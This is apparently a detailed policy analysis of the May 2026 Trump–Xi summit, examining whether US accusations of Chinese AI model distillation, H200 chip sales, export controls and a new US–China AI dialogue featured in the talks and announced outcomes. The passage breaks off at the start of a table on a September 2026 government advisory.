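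Trivium's conclusion probably goes too far if it includes chipmaking equipment. In the days before the summit, Chinese officials publicly attacked the MATCH Act, which would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to align their equipment controls with American ones. Foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian called it "malicious blocking and suppression". China cannot build enough of its own chips without that equipment, so it has much more reason to oppose these controls than to ask for H200s.

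Chinese negotiators could also have raised the controls elsewhere, such as at Wednesday's meeting in South Korea between Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng. China's commerce ministry described the exchanges there as "candid, in-depth and constructive". Greer's denial does not cover that meeting. His remarks show that chip controls were not an important part of Thursday's talks between the presidents, but Chinese officials may still have been asking for changes.

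### Trump's answer on cyberattacks

On the plane, a reporter asked whether Trump had talked to Xi about Chinese cyberattacks in the United States. Trump said he had, and that Xi had responded by talking about American attacks in China. "You know, what they do, we do too," Trump said. He compared this to espionage, saying "we spy like hell on them, too".

The reporter then asked whether Trump meant spying or infrastructure. Nearly every capable government spies, but a country that hides code in a rival's power grid may be preparing to shut it down. Nextgov's *Trump says he and Xi discussed cyberattacks and spying between US, China* (2026) explains that American officials believe the Chinese group Volt Typhoon has broken into power and water systems so that it could disrupt them if China invaded Taiwan. Trump replied that he was talking about spying. When the reporter pressed him on infrastructure,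 he said, "Well, you don't know that," then said it was "very possible" and that the United States was doing things to China as well.

Williams and Badgi called this a "notable public concession for a sitting president". American intelligence agencies describe China as the most active and persistent cyber threat to the United States, and officials have spent years trying to persuade other governments that China's behaviour is unusual. Trump instead treated the two countries as equals and cast doubt on his own agencies' findings about Volt Typhoon. Williams and Badgi thought Xi appeared to have steered the conversation from Chinese hacking to American operations.

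Trump's remarks can be read more favourably as a warning to Xi. He recalled telling Xi that "we do a lot of stuff to you that you don't know about", which might make China more cautious. The administration's cyber strategy also relies on deterring attackers with offensive operations. But the warning would work just as well in private, and by repeating it to reporters Trump gave Beijing a quotation it could use the next time Washington accused it of hacking.

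Nextgov suggested that Trump's account might imply that Beijing had to some extent acknowledged its own hacking. The transcript offers little support for this, because Trump said that Xi had talked about American attacks, not that he had admitted to Chinese ones. The White House and the Chinese embassy did not immediately respond to Nextgov's request for comment.

Williams and Badgi also noted that in December 2025 the administration had paused plans for sanctions over Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign that may have exposed the phone data of nearly every American, because officials feared sanctions would damage the trade truce. Trump's answer in May was consistent with how his administration had handled Chinese hacking before.

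### Whether anyone raised distillation

No public record shows that an American raised distillation with Xi or in a side meeting. Trump did not mention it to Baier or to the reporters on Air Force One, Rubio did not mention it to Llamas, and Bessent and Greer did not mention it in their published remarks about the talks. Nobody asked Guo about it on 14 or 15 May, three weeks after he called the accusation groundless.

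The interviewers did not ask the Americans about it either. The technology questions on the plane were about chips, AI guardrails and cyberattacks. When asked about AI risks, Trump said that he and Xi had discussed "almost everything you could discuss, except for a reduction of tariffs", but that answer is too broad to be evidence that they discussed any particular subject.

A few other remarks came close to distillation without mentioning it. Rubio said it would be "dumb" to sell America's best technology to a country that could "reverse engineer it and leapfrog it", but he was explaining which chips to sell. He also said the United States would always discuss unfair competition with China, but his examples were industries such as lithium batteries. The Next Web cited an account in Time that the two sides had discussed "model misuse" in outline. The phrase could cover copying, but it appeared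 beside autonomous weapons and AI with military uses, so it more likely meant harmful uses of the models.

The side meetings offer no better evidence. None of these accounts describes a conversation involving Kratsios, who wrote the April memo and travelled with Trump. Elon Musk, who met Premier Li with Huang and Tim Cook, had a direct interest in the matter. In September, American agencies listed Grok, his company's model, among those that Chinese developers had distilled, Chan of the Associated Press reported. Nothing public shows that Musk complained to Li. American diplomats could also protest separately, since the State Department had sent instructions for a demarche in April.

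None of the analysts who discussed the summit's technology content reported that distillation had come up. McGuire's subjects to watch were the freeze on new technology restrictions, AI chip exports and a possible AI dialogue. He warned that China would use such a dialogue to "extract technology", though he seemed to mean that China would ask for American technology rather than copy models. Williams and Badgi listed distillation among the unresolved problems, and a Bloomberg article carried by The Star mentioned it only as background to Trump's remarks.

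In July, a reporter asked White House press secretary Karoline Leavitt whether the alleged theft of American models would feature in Trump's next meeting with Xi. She said she had attended some of their discussions, that "a wide range of topics" always came up, and that she imagined this one would be of high importance to the president, according to IANS's *China AI theft may feature in Trump-Xi talks* (2026). She was not reported as saying that Trump had already raised it in May, although that would have been an easy way to show that he took it seriously.

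Distillation was therefore probably not a major subject of the talks. The administration had made the accusation publicly and Congress was pressing for action, so officials had good reason to publicize a confrontation with Xi. A brief complaint could still have gone unreported, because several short interviews and two summaries cover very little of a nine-hour visit. Heidi Crebo-Rediker, speaking in the same briefing as McGuire, found it hard to imagine that rare earths had not come up in private, although neither government had mentioned discussing them by then.

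### What each side said, by issue

| Issue | American participants | Chinese officials |
|---|---|---|
| Model copying | No known statement that anyone raised it | No mention at the foreign ministry's briefings on 14 and 15 May |
| H200 purchases | Trump said that the chip "did come up"; Rubio said the leaders had not been that specific; Greer called purchases China's decision | No specific comment on the H200 |
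| Export controls | Greer said that they had not been discussed at the meeting | Guo said China's position was already clear, but not whether the leaders had discussed it |
| AI safety | Bessent promised talks and a protocol; Trump said the countries might work together on guardrails | Guo gave general support for open and inclusive AI development |
| Cyberattacks | Trump said that he had raised them and that Xi had replied with American attacks | The embassy did not immediately respond to Nextgov |

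## What the two governments announced afterwards

The two governments had no signed text to publish, so each wrote its own account of the results. MOFCOM, China's commerce ministry, released a summary on Saturday 16 May, and the White House released a fact sheet the next day. China's foreign ministry made the only announcement about AI, on Tuesday 19 May. A promise that appears in just one of these documents is only the issuing government's claim about what the other agreed to.

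MOFCOM called its five points "preliminary outcomes" and said the two sides were still working out the details. The White House announced "Historic Deals". Third World Network, a Malaysia-based research and advocacy group, thought only the Chinese side had given a clear sign of any agreement, and dismissed the soybean and Boeing purchases as "unsubstantiated claims". This dismissal was too harsh about the aircraft, because MOFCOM confirmed an order for 200 when it gave more detail on 20 May.

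The last column of the table combines the foreign ministry's statement with that second MOFCOM briefing. Xinhua's *China's commerce ministry elaborates on outcomes of China-U.S. economic, trade consultations* (2026) summarises the briefing.

| Subject | MOFCOM, 16 May | White House, 17 May | Chinese statements, 19 and 20 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| New boards | One for trade and one for investment | The same two, with the trade board covering "non-sensitive goods" | Trade board to discuss tariff cuts on at least $30 billion of goods from each country |
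| Tariffs | Equivalent cuts agreed in principle | No mention | Chosen products to get most-favoured-nation rates or lower |
| Aircraft | A purchase, with no number, and an American guarantee of engines and parts | 200 Boeing aircraft | 200 Boeing aircraft, with engines and spare parts |
| Farm goods | Better market access in both directions | Chinese purchases of at least $17 billion a year through 2028, plus soybeans | Better market access, with no sum |
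| Rare earths | No mention | China "will address" American concerns | China reviews compliant applications for civilian use |
| AI | No mention | No mention | Agreement to launch a dialogue |
| Chips and American export controls | No mention | No mention | No mention |
| Distillation | No mention | No mention | No mention |

Outsiders could check the beef item. *The Xi-Trump Summit* (Huld, 2026), an article for the business publication China Briefing, reports that the White House said China had renewed the registrations of more than 400 American beef plants, and that the US Meat Export Federation counted 425 renewals and 77 new registrations. The $17 billion figure is less certain because MOFCOM did not confirm it.

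Rare earths are the weakest item on the American list. MOFCOM left them out of its first summary, as The Express Tribune's *China has agreed to address US concerns over rare earth shortages* (2026) pointed out. The White House named four minerals, including yttrium and scandium, which chipmakers and the aerospace and defence industries use and China had controlled especially tightly. But a promise to "address" concerns sets no quantity or deadline, and MOFCOM's later answer mostly described its existing licensing rules. The White House had already announced the "de facto removal" of these controls after Busan, so it was now reporting much the same concession in weaker terms.

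The American guarantee to supply aircraft engines appears only in the Chinese accounts, not in the White House's. It is the only item in which Washington promised to keep supplying an American technology.

The White House fact sheet does not mention AI, distillation, chips or American export controls. The only technology restrictions it mentions are China's, on equipment and know-how for processing rare earths. MOFCOM's summary also omits AI, but this means little because it covered only economic and trade talks. The fact sheet also covered Iran's nuclear programme, North Korea and the two countries' plans to host the G20 and APEC summits, so it could reasonably have included AI.

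### Two boards and the word "non-sensitive"

The White House called the Board of Trade and the Board of Investment the "cornerstone" of the agreement. The Board of Trade would let the two governments "manage bilateral trade across non-sensitive goods". Neither government defined "non-sensitive" in May. When they published details of their tariff cuts in September, the products included American farm commodities, medical devices and Chinese consumer items (Miller, 2026, *US, China agree on $60 billion in tariff cuts on goods*).

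Advanced AI chips can hardly count as non-sensitive goods, because Washington requires a licence to export them to China on national security grounds. The main obstacle for the H200 in May was that buyers needed Beijing's permission to import it, not a tariff that the board could cut.

The distillation dispute fits even less well, because a company that sells API access to a model is selling a service, and the complaint is about what some customers do with the model's answers. A board that manages trade in goods would have no obvious reason to take up the dispute, even if both governments dropped the word "non-sensitive".

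MOFCOM did not use that word. It said the boards would discuss the two sides' "respective concerns in the areas of trade and investment", and China has long regarded American chip controls as a trade concern. A Chinese negotiator could therefore try to raise the controls at the board, and an American could answer by pointing to the fact sheet. The May documents do not settle which description takes precedence.

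The Board of Investment has a looser remit. The White House described it as a forum for "investment-related issues", with no exclusion for sensitive technology. Cory Combs of the research firm Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's forum on the summit, thought it could become a "defining mechanism" for moving Chinese technology into the United States. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was to chair the board, had said it would ensure that non-sensitive investments "don't get referred to CFIUS", the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign deals for security risks. Combs's argument depends on who runs the board, because someone has to decide which investments are non-sensitive. He expected the Treasury to be more open to Chinese money than other agencies.

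Combs put AI among the obviously sensitive fields, so the board would matter in borderline cases. Combs gave the example of batteries, a field led by private Chinese firms. Washington might accept a Chinese battery for an American electric car but hesitate over one that powers an AI data centre. It might also let a Chinese company license its manufacturing process and build a factory while keeping out its electronics and software. Combs was making a forecast about a board that had not yet met, and the fact sheet gives the board no authority over CFIUS. But the forecast describes a plausible way a trade forum could affect the AI industry without dealing with models or chips.

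The board could also discuss investment-related cases like Manus, the AI company that Beijing had stopped Meta from buying three weeks earlier, although neither government said the board would consider it.

Junmin Wang, a sociologist at the University of Memphis, thought the boards would be most useful for preventing "surprise attacks", because officials who meet regularly are less likely to break the truce with a sudden measure. The White House's April memo was roughly this kind of surprise, but neither board's published remit would have required Washington to give notice of it.

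### An AI dialogue with no date or agenda

Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun avoided a question about AI results on 15 May. When the state broadcaster CCTV asked on 19 May, he said that Trump and Xi had held constructive exchanges on AI and had "agreed to launch government-to-government dialogue on AI" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on May 19, 2026*, 2026). The ministry may well have expected the question, since CCTV belongs to the state. Guo gave no date, place, agenda or list of participants for the dialogue.

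Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* noted that the White House had not formally announced the dialogue, and that Trump and Bessent had confirmed it only in interviews. Aisafetychina's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reported that Bessent ranked the AI talks among the summit's three most important achievements, alongside those on trade and investment. The fact sheet covered trade and investment but not AI.

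The Biden administration had been more open about the talks in Geneva in May 2024. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson* (2024), released after the meeting, named the two American officials who led the delegation and the six Chinese government and party bodies that took part. The comparison is a little unfair because in May 2026 there had been no meeting to describe, but the White House could at least have announced that it had agreed to one.

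Reports also differed on whether the leaders had agreed to start a dialogue on AI or resume one. AFP and the foreign ministry's transcript both used "launch". Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) used "hold". A week later, an introduction by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) used "resume". Another version of that introduction, CISS's *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?* (2026), contains both "launch" and "resumption".

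"Resume" fits because the two governments had already met in Geneva in 2024. Beijing described that meeting as the first of an "inter-governmental dialogue" on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), but no second meeting followed. "Launch" fits if the governments wanted a new format. In 2024 the foreign ministry had led for China, and the National Security Council and State Department for the United States. Before the summit, China had reportedly suggested a mechanism under Bessent and a vice finance minister instead. Neither government explained the difference in wording. It could reflect a real difference about who would run the talks, but the several English versions of Guo's single answer are more likely just loose translation.

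Bessent indicated that talks could begin within four to eight weeks, or between mid-June and mid-July. China did not confirm this timeline, which seemed optimistic because officials had taken six months to meet after Xi and Biden agreed on the earlier dialogue in San Francisco in November 2023. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported on 21 July that the governments were planning talks for September but had still not settled the participants or the agenda.

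### Whether the dialogue covered distillation

China's announcement did not say whether the dialogue would cover distillation or any other topic. Bessent was the only American official to give a purpose, which was to stop powerful models from spreading to "non-state actors". He was talking about the danger from criminals and terrorists, although a private company such as Moonshot is also literally a non-state actor. He did not connect the talks with the White House's accusation.

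Before the summit, China's ambassador to Washington, Xie Feng, hinted at a wider agenda, saying the two countries should "check brakes before setting off" and compete to be safest. The Chinese scholars whose views aisafetychina collected wanted to discuss nuclear command systems, cyberattacks, biological risks, incident reporting and AI agents that escape control. None of the proposals it summarises addresses the copying of models. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University warned against using AI security as an "all-purpose justification" for restrictions on open-source models, cloud services and other things. Chinese officials who shared that view would probably see a discussion of distillation as an attempt to restrain Chinese companies.

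Some Americans wanted distillation on the agenda. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society proposed a crisis mechanism in which the governments would define red lines on several subjects, including "model theft". MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, thought this was too much for the talks. They wanted technical experts to compare how they test models and reduce risks, with neither government asking for concessions. They would also exclude export controls and Chinese access to American models from the talks. Their plan is more realistic for a first meeting, because a complaint about theft invites a denial, while experts can explain their testing methods without conceding anything. But it would provide no separate forum for the distillation dispute.

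The paper came out in July 2026, two months after the summit. The two governments had not announced a basic agenda by then, so outside experts could still argue about it.

An agenda would not necessarily have excluded distillation. In 2024 the official agenda covered AI's technological risks, global governance and "other issues of respective concern", and each delegation used the opportunity to complain about the other's conduct. A similar catch-all in 2026 would have allowed American officials to raise distillation.

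### When Washington licensed the H200s

Neither government's list includes the other apparent result of the summit, American permission for about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200. It became public when Reuters reported it on Thursday 14 May, the day of the formal talks. Some outlets then treated the licences as if they had been granted that day. IntelliNews wrote in *Washington approves Nvidia sales as Trump visits Beijing* (2026) that the move "coincides with" Trump's arrival.

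*US clears H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026), a copy of the Reuters report published by Aaj News in Pakistan, is timestamped 2:16 p.m. local time, or 5:16 p.m. in Beijing. Its photograph shows Jensen Huang leaving after the welcome ceremony. Trump and Xi had held their formal talks that morning, so this copy appeared after the talks, though Reuters may have released its own version earlier.

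Reuters's three sources said the Commerce Department had approved the companies but did not say when, and Reuters gave no date for the licences. The only details it presented as new were the buyers' names and their relationships with Nvidia and its distributors. One distributor, Lenovo, confirmed on the record that it had approval to sell the chip in China. The Commerce Department declined to comment.

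At least some of the licences were much older than the summit, since Washington had approved small amounts by February and Huang spoke of many licensed customers in March, as Axios reported. Lutnick's complaint in April about Beijing's obstruction also makes more sense if Washington had already cleared some buyers. Other licences may have been newer. On 21 May, MLex's *Nvidia excludes China data center revenue from outlook amid H200 delay* (2026) described the clearances as recent and put the number at more than ten companies. The Reuters figure was most likely a running total, built up over at least three months, that happened to become public during the visit.

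No public evidence shows that the licences were part of a bargain. A licence that Nvidia already held in March would have been a weak offer to Xi in May. Beijing could have made the more valuable concession by letting the chips in, but it did not. On 20 May Nvidia forecast revenue of $91 billion for the next quarter, assuming none would come from data-centre computing chips in China. Chief financial officer Colette Kress told investors that the company had earned nothing from the licences and was "uncertain whether any imports will be allowed", according to CEOInterviews' *Colette Kress on China export controls*.

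The two governments may have reached private understandings. Washington could have issued a few late licences as a gesture, and Xi could have promised to consider imports. But any such gesture had no visible effect in the week after the summit, and one of Reuters' sources described pressure in Beijing to block the orders or vet them closely. Chinese officials were already looking for foreign dependencies to remove because of two new regulations on supply chain security, and a large order of American chips would create a new dependency.

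Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, also writing for DigiChina, saw a contest within the Chinese government between security hawks and officials who wanted faster AI development. She suggested watching how many chips arrived and what companies used them for, rather than how many licences Washington granted. Aidan Powers-Riggs of CSIS said that buying H200s would also tie Chinese AI to supply chains that run through Taiwan, which may be harder for Beijing to accept than depending on Nvidia.

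### What remained open

The governments did not extend the Busan truce, most of which was due to expire on 9 and 10 November. Bessent told Reuters on 19 May that the United States was "not in a rush to extend" it because "things are stable." The next day China's commerce ministry said an extension was "in the common interest of both countries". Trade Representative Jamieson Greer saw "a willingness on both sides" but did not commit to an extension, saying, "We'll see about that."

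Triolo thought the summit was mainly meant to reaffirm the promise made at Busan to avoid major escalations, especially over chips and rare earths, and that this "did not appear to happen." He suspected serious disagreements within both governments about the terms. MOFCOM did partly reaffirm the promise by listing continued implementation of earlier agreements as its first point. The White House mentioned the October deal only in connection with soybeans.

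The tariff part of the truce had also changed since Busan. The Supreme Court had struck down the two 10% duties Trump had imposed on Chinese goods under emergency powers, and a temporary 10% duty had replaced them. The administration was using two investigations under Section 301 of the Trade Act to restore the old total. Bessent believed China would accept this "as long as they don't go higher", and MOFCOM said it hoped American tariffs would not exceed the level agreed after Busan. Huld counts this as a closed deal. The two governments' statements are compatible, but neither published an agreement, and it was unclear whether China would drop the investigations it had opened in response.

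The suspension of the affiliates rule was the most important part of the truce for AI companies. Under the May documents, the rule could still return in November, and Washington could still impose new chip controls or sanction the labs it accused of distillation.

The White House adopted a version of the "strategic stability" phrase that Beijing might cite against such measures, but added "on the basis of fairness and reciprocity", which American officials could cite to justify them. Xi's visit to Washington was later planned for 24 September, which would leave less than seven weeks to settle the truce before it began to expire.

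## Why the accusation stayed out of the published results

No American official has publicly explained why the White House left distillation out of its account of the summit. In the following weeks, analysts suggested several reasons why technology in general got so little attention. Most of these analysts were thinking of chips or AI safety, so applying their reasons to distillation is an inference.

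A Chinese veto probably doesn't explain the omission. In Brookings' *What Beijing got from the Trump-Xi summit* (2026), Ryan Hass recalled that the two governments used to negotiate joint statements, later moved to separate but coordinated fact sheets, and in May published statements that were "just separate". The White House could therefore have mentioned distillation without Beijing's consent, much as it did with rare earths, which China's first summary left out.

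### Protecting the truce

The best-supported explanation is that both leaders wanted to preserve the truce. Before the summit, Chatham House listed three concrete American aims: a steady supply of rare earths, a trade board for non-sensitive sectors, and Chinese purchases.

Rare earths gave Trump a strong reason to be careful. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Making Sense of the Trump-Xi Summit*, Heidi Crebo-Rediker called them a "Sword of Damocles" over any strategic move against China. The United States had used up many of its advanced weapons in the Middle East and needed rare earths and magnets to replace them. Just before the summit, Ian Williams wrote in *China’s theft of American AI tech is becoming more brazen* that Xi appeared confident that the Iran war had left Trump with few ways to respond.

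The administration had been holding back on measures against China since at least 2025. Free Malaysia Today's *Trump pauses export controls to bolster China trade deal* (2025) cited a Financial Times report that the Commerce Department's export-control bureau had been told to avoid tough moves on China. In February 2026, a Reuters story carried by The Standard, *US China trade detente fuels mothballing of key China tech curbs*, reported that the administration had shelved a ban on China Telecom's American operations and restrictions on Chinese equipment in American data centres. Wendy Cutler, a former trade official, told Reuters that for Beijing, stabilization meant no more export controls or "other restrictive tech measures". She thought China's willingness to use rare earths as leverage "ties the president's hands".

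This explains why Washington did not punish Chinese labs, but it is a weaker explanation for why Washington's published results did not mention them. The truce had survived the April memo and that spring's sanctions on Chinese firms. A complaint without a penalty was not the kind of restriction Cutler described, so Trump could probably have made one without ending the truce.

### Accusers and negotiators

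Another explanation is that the administration was divided. Kratsios had written the accusation, while Bessent and Greer negotiated on trade. Axios reported that China hawks had been working against better relations with Beijing. Paul Triolo wrote in DigiChina that the détente would stay fragile unless both presidents could "restrain hardliners at home".

Bessent was also the main American voice on AI in Beijing. Fudan University researchers attribute this partly to the departure of David Sacks, who left his post as Trump's AI adviser in March and moved to an advisory council. Because Bessent was responsible for the economic deal too, he had a reason to keep a theft complaint from interfering with it. This is an inference from his two roles, and Bessent has not said so himself.

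The evidence of a division inside the Commerce Department is stronger. Two people told Reuters that Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler had delayed the measures the department later shelved, saying he needed support from the White House and Lutnick. After the Busan truce, the department's leaders told staff in the office that handled foreign technology threats to "focus on Iran and Russia", and in January the department removed the office's head.

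By July, though, the negotiators were also accusing China. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported that Bessent, Greer and Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, had all made claims of intellectual property theft similar to Kratsios's. They were responding to a new allegation that Moonshot had copied Anthropic's Fable model, so they may have changed their minds since May. But they made these claims two months before Xi was due in Washington, so they were evidently willing to accuse China while negotiating with it. Any disagreement in May was probably about when to make the accusation rather than whether it was true.

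### Why Beijing did not seek a bargain

A deal in which Washington relaxed its chip controls and Beijing restrained its AI labs would have required Beijing to want the chips. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) shared Trivium's view that Beijing felt less need for relief from the controls. Kyle Chan said in the Brookings discussion that Beijing thought it had substantial leverage and saw no need to give Trump a win.

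The Fudan researchers cite figures showing that Chinese companies made more than 41% of the AI accelerators shipped in China in 2025. They also argue that accepting the H200 on American terms, with revenue-sharing and compulsory testing, could mean recognising Washington's authority over supply-chain rules.

However, China was still very short of computing power. Chris McGuire told the Council on Foreign Relations briefing that Chinese chips were about one-eighth as good as American ones and that China made about one-tenth as many. By those figures, the United States produced about 80 times as much AI computing power. He said Chinese companies were "clamoring" for the H200, and thought Beijing was overestimating its own production. If he was right, Beijing needed a deal, but its confidence would still explain why it did not ask for one.

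This explains the absence of a deal, but Washington did not need to wait for China to ask for chips before complaining about copying.

### An easier AI subject

Mythos had made both governments more worried about hackers, which gave them an AI subject they could discuss without accusing each other. Kyle Chan described the two governments' shared concern as the danger that a criminal organisation, terrorist group or lone attacker might use advanced AI to attack infrastructure or develop a biological weapon. The Fudan researchers argue that Bessent's focus on "non-state actors" moved the discussion from the two countries' rivalry to a threat they shared.

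Bringing up distillation would have shifted the talks from shared risks back to rivalry. McGuire recommended keeping export controls and access to technology out of any talks on shared risks, to avoid a repeat of the 2024 dialogue. Insisting on this separation would have been awkward for Washington if it raised its own complaint about technology in the same talks.

Later events only partly support this explanation. Trump and Xi agreed in September to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But before that meeting, The Straits Times' *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* (2026) listed copying among the disputes, so interest in shared risks had not displaced it. In May, Trump said he had discussed both guardrails and Chinese cyberattacks with Xi, which suggests that discussing cooperation did not rule out discussing hostile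 acts.

### Other channels, and little to trade

The United States was already pursuing the accusation through other channels, including the State Department's protest, the model theft bill in Congress and the intelligence sharing with AI companies described in The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation*. Anthropic also kept up public pressure with a report published on 14 May, the day of the formal talks, which warned that distillation and loopholes in chip controls could help Chinese labs narrow the American lead to a few months.

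No official is known to have said that these channels made a discussion between the presidents unnecessary. Chmura (2026) made the closest published argument in *Trump-Xi Summit*, saying that the most sensitive technology disputes needed sustained work by technical, regulatory and security officials. That is a good reason not to expect the leaders to settle the details, but a president can still complain about something his officials are handling.

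An agreement would have been difficult in any case. Beijing denied the conduct, and Chan of the Associated Press reported that it was still rejecting the claims in September. Xi would have had to restrain Chinese companies from doing something his government said they were not doing. Trump had no published government evidence to cite and no existing penalty to offer to lift. American companies could not easily have checked whether Xi kept any promise he made.

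These obstacles and the truce are probably enough to explain why there was no agreement. They explain less well why there was no public complaint, especially since an earlier American president had raised a similar dispute with Xi and got a promise from him.

### The 2015 agreement on commercial hacking

In September 2015, Barack Obama received Xi in Washington after years of American complaints that Chinese state-backed hackers were stealing trade secrets for Chinese companies. The United States had indicted five Chinese military hackers in 2014. By August 2015, it was reportedly preparing sanctions on companies that had benefited from the thefts (Burke, 2021, *The Obama-Xi Summit and the Prospects for a Global Norm*). Nine days before the two presidents announced their agreement, Obama called the alleged theft "an act of aggression that has to stop" (Congressional Research Service, *Chinese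 President Xi’s September 2015 State Visit*).

The White House's *President Xi Jinping’s State Visit to the United States* (2015) reports that both governments agreed not to "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give companies a competitive advantage. They also agreed to hold ministerial talks on cybercrime twice a year and set up a hotline. The American Presidency Project's *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015) records Xi stating the commitment himself. Because both governments made the same promise about the future, neither had to admit past wrongdoing. Beijing's denial in 2026 therefore did not rule out a similar agreement.

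Seeking aircraft sales did not prevent Trump from complaining about copying either. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015) includes both a pledge on intellectual property and an order for 300 Boeing aircraft. Unlike Trump, though, Obama was not negotiating under a recent threat to rare-earth supplies.

Hacking did decline. Segal's *The U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later* cites figures from the security company FireEye showing that network compromises by the China-based groups it tracked fell from 60 in February 2013 to fewer than 10 by May 2016. The two governments held two rounds of talks in the first year and had the hotline running by August 2016. The G20 countries adopted similar language in November 2015.

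The agreement may not have caused much of the decline, however. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) dates the start of the decline to mid-2014, more than a year before Xi's promise. Segal (2016), in *Cyber Week in Review*, warned that the report did not prove the agreement was working and listed other possible causes, including American pressure, Xi's anti-corruption campaign and the reorganisation of the Chinese military. Hackers may also have become harder to detect. Lawfare noted that FireEye still found China-based groups inside American semiconductor firms after late 2015.

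The agreement did not last. In spring 2018 the US Trade Representative's office claimed that China had violated it (Mitchell 2018, *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage*). Burke notes that Obama and Xi never defined the line between commercial and national security hacking, so Chinese leaders may have thought the agreement allowed the theft of technology with both civilian and military uses. A promise about AI models would have the same weakness, because the models also have both uses.

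The two disputes also differ in ways that made an agreement harder in 2026.

| | Commercial hacking, 2015 | Distillation, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged conduct | Breaking into company networks | Querying models through concealed accounts |
| Alleged culprits | Military officers and state-backed groups | AI companies |
| Public evidence | An indictment of five military hackers, and security companies' research | Reports by the affected companies |
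| American threat | Sanctions reportedly in preparation | A promise to explore accountability measures |
| Who could check compliance | Security companies that tracked hacking groups | Mainly the companies whose models were queried |

A government's promise about its own hackers would not cover a lab that distils models on its own initiative. The Chinese list from 2015 also included a broader statement that states and companies should not use "illegal methods" to gain commercial benefits. But distillation may be only a breach of contract, so a Chinese lab could argue that the statement did not apply to it.

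Obama also had more leverage because he could threaten sanctions and say that the American government did not steal commercial secrets for profit. In 2026 the Trump administration had paused its Salt Typhoon sanctions. Trump's remarks on the flight home were about spying rather than commercial theft, but they still made it harder to present China's conduct as exceptional.

Still, the Council on Foreign Relations called the 2015 agreement politically surprising, because Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance had given China a counterargument and the indictments had won little international support. The obstacles in 2026 were probably greater, but they do not prove that an agreement was impossible.

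### Whether the silence was a mistake

William Reinsch, a trade specialist, thought Washington had conceded too much. In CSIS's *A Summit of Equals*, he lists intellectual property theft among the longstanding American complaints that did not appear to have come up. He writes that nobody had expected a breakthrough on these complaints, but earlier administrations had kept raising them, and the summit suggested that the United States had "largely given up on them". Jonathan Czin of Brookings also thought the two countries should probably discuss their differences instead of setting them aside. Like Doshi, he worried about the phrase "strategic stability", which he called a trap. FDD's *U.S.-China Summit Underlines Stalemate Between Washington and Beijing* (2026) urged Washington to reject China's framing and strengthen export controls.

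Others saw more value in restraint. Patricia Kim, also of Brookings, said that working towards a stable relationship was "a good thing in and of itself", though she expected the two governments to disagree about what stability required. Triolo argued that escalating to force concessions no longer worked and hurt private companies and allies. Williams and Badgi of CSIS thought symbolic meetings between leaders were a poor way to resolve technology disputes. They did not want Washington to drop the disputes, but called for American agencies to work out clear national positions on AI and export controls first.

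The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Reinsch also called the old complaints intractable and a relationship of equals "a realistic outcome", which is close to the case for restraint. That case is convincing as an argument against seeking a distillation agreement in May, when Trump had little to threaten or offer and could not have checked whether Xi kept his word.

That reasoning is less convincing as an argument for saying nothing, because the White House could have recorded its objection in one sentence of its own fact sheet. Persistence may also have mattered in the earlier dispute. Obama said he had been discussing hacking with Xi since their 2013 meeting at Sunnylands in California, two years before the agreement. If Trump did not mention distillation to Xi in May, he delayed the start of any similar effort, though the omission from the fact sheet mattered much less if he complained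 privately.

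## From new accusations to the Washington summit and the November chip rule

Trump and Xi met twice more by the end of November 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Over the same months the Trump administration repeated its distillation accusation in far more detail and then restricted Chinese companies' use of American chips outside China.

### A June order to protect American models

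On 5 June, three weeks after leaving Beijing, Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (The White House, 2026). Most of it is about getting AI to the armed forces and intelligence agencies faster, but one paragraph deals with distillation. That paragraph gave the defence and energy secretaries, the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the National Security Agency (NSA) 120 days to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies". The partnerships were to help protect the most advanced American models, "including from malicious distillation attacks".

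The April memo had promised companies information and coordination but set no date. NSPM-11 was a presidential order with named officials and a deadline of 3 October. It was still purely defensive. Companies could decline to take part, and the order contained no penalties for labs that copied their models.

Much of the help offered also had little to do with distillation. Officials could vet a company's employees and strengthen the security of its data centres. Both measures make it harder to steal a model's weights, but neither stops a customer who reaches the model through a reseller and saves the answers. The intelligence sharing was more relevant, because a company sees only its own traffic and may not know who is behind it.

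The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China* called the campaigns described in April the order's "explicit concern". That is a reasonable reading, although the order's public text never mentions China or defines distillation. The order tells the Director of National Intelligence to prioritise collecting and analysing foreign AI technologies that threaten the United States, and the Secretary of State to plan how to share the findings with allies. In April it had been unclear whether the government knew anything about distillation beyond what the companies had told it, and the order made finding out about it a task for the intelligence agencies.

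### Six companies named in September

The government gave its most detailed account of the charge on 8 September, in NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). CISA is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect American networks. The three agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. (Chan of the Associated Press listed only four of them, leaving out MiniMax and StepFun.)

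| Company | Period alleged | American models | What the agencies said it was after |
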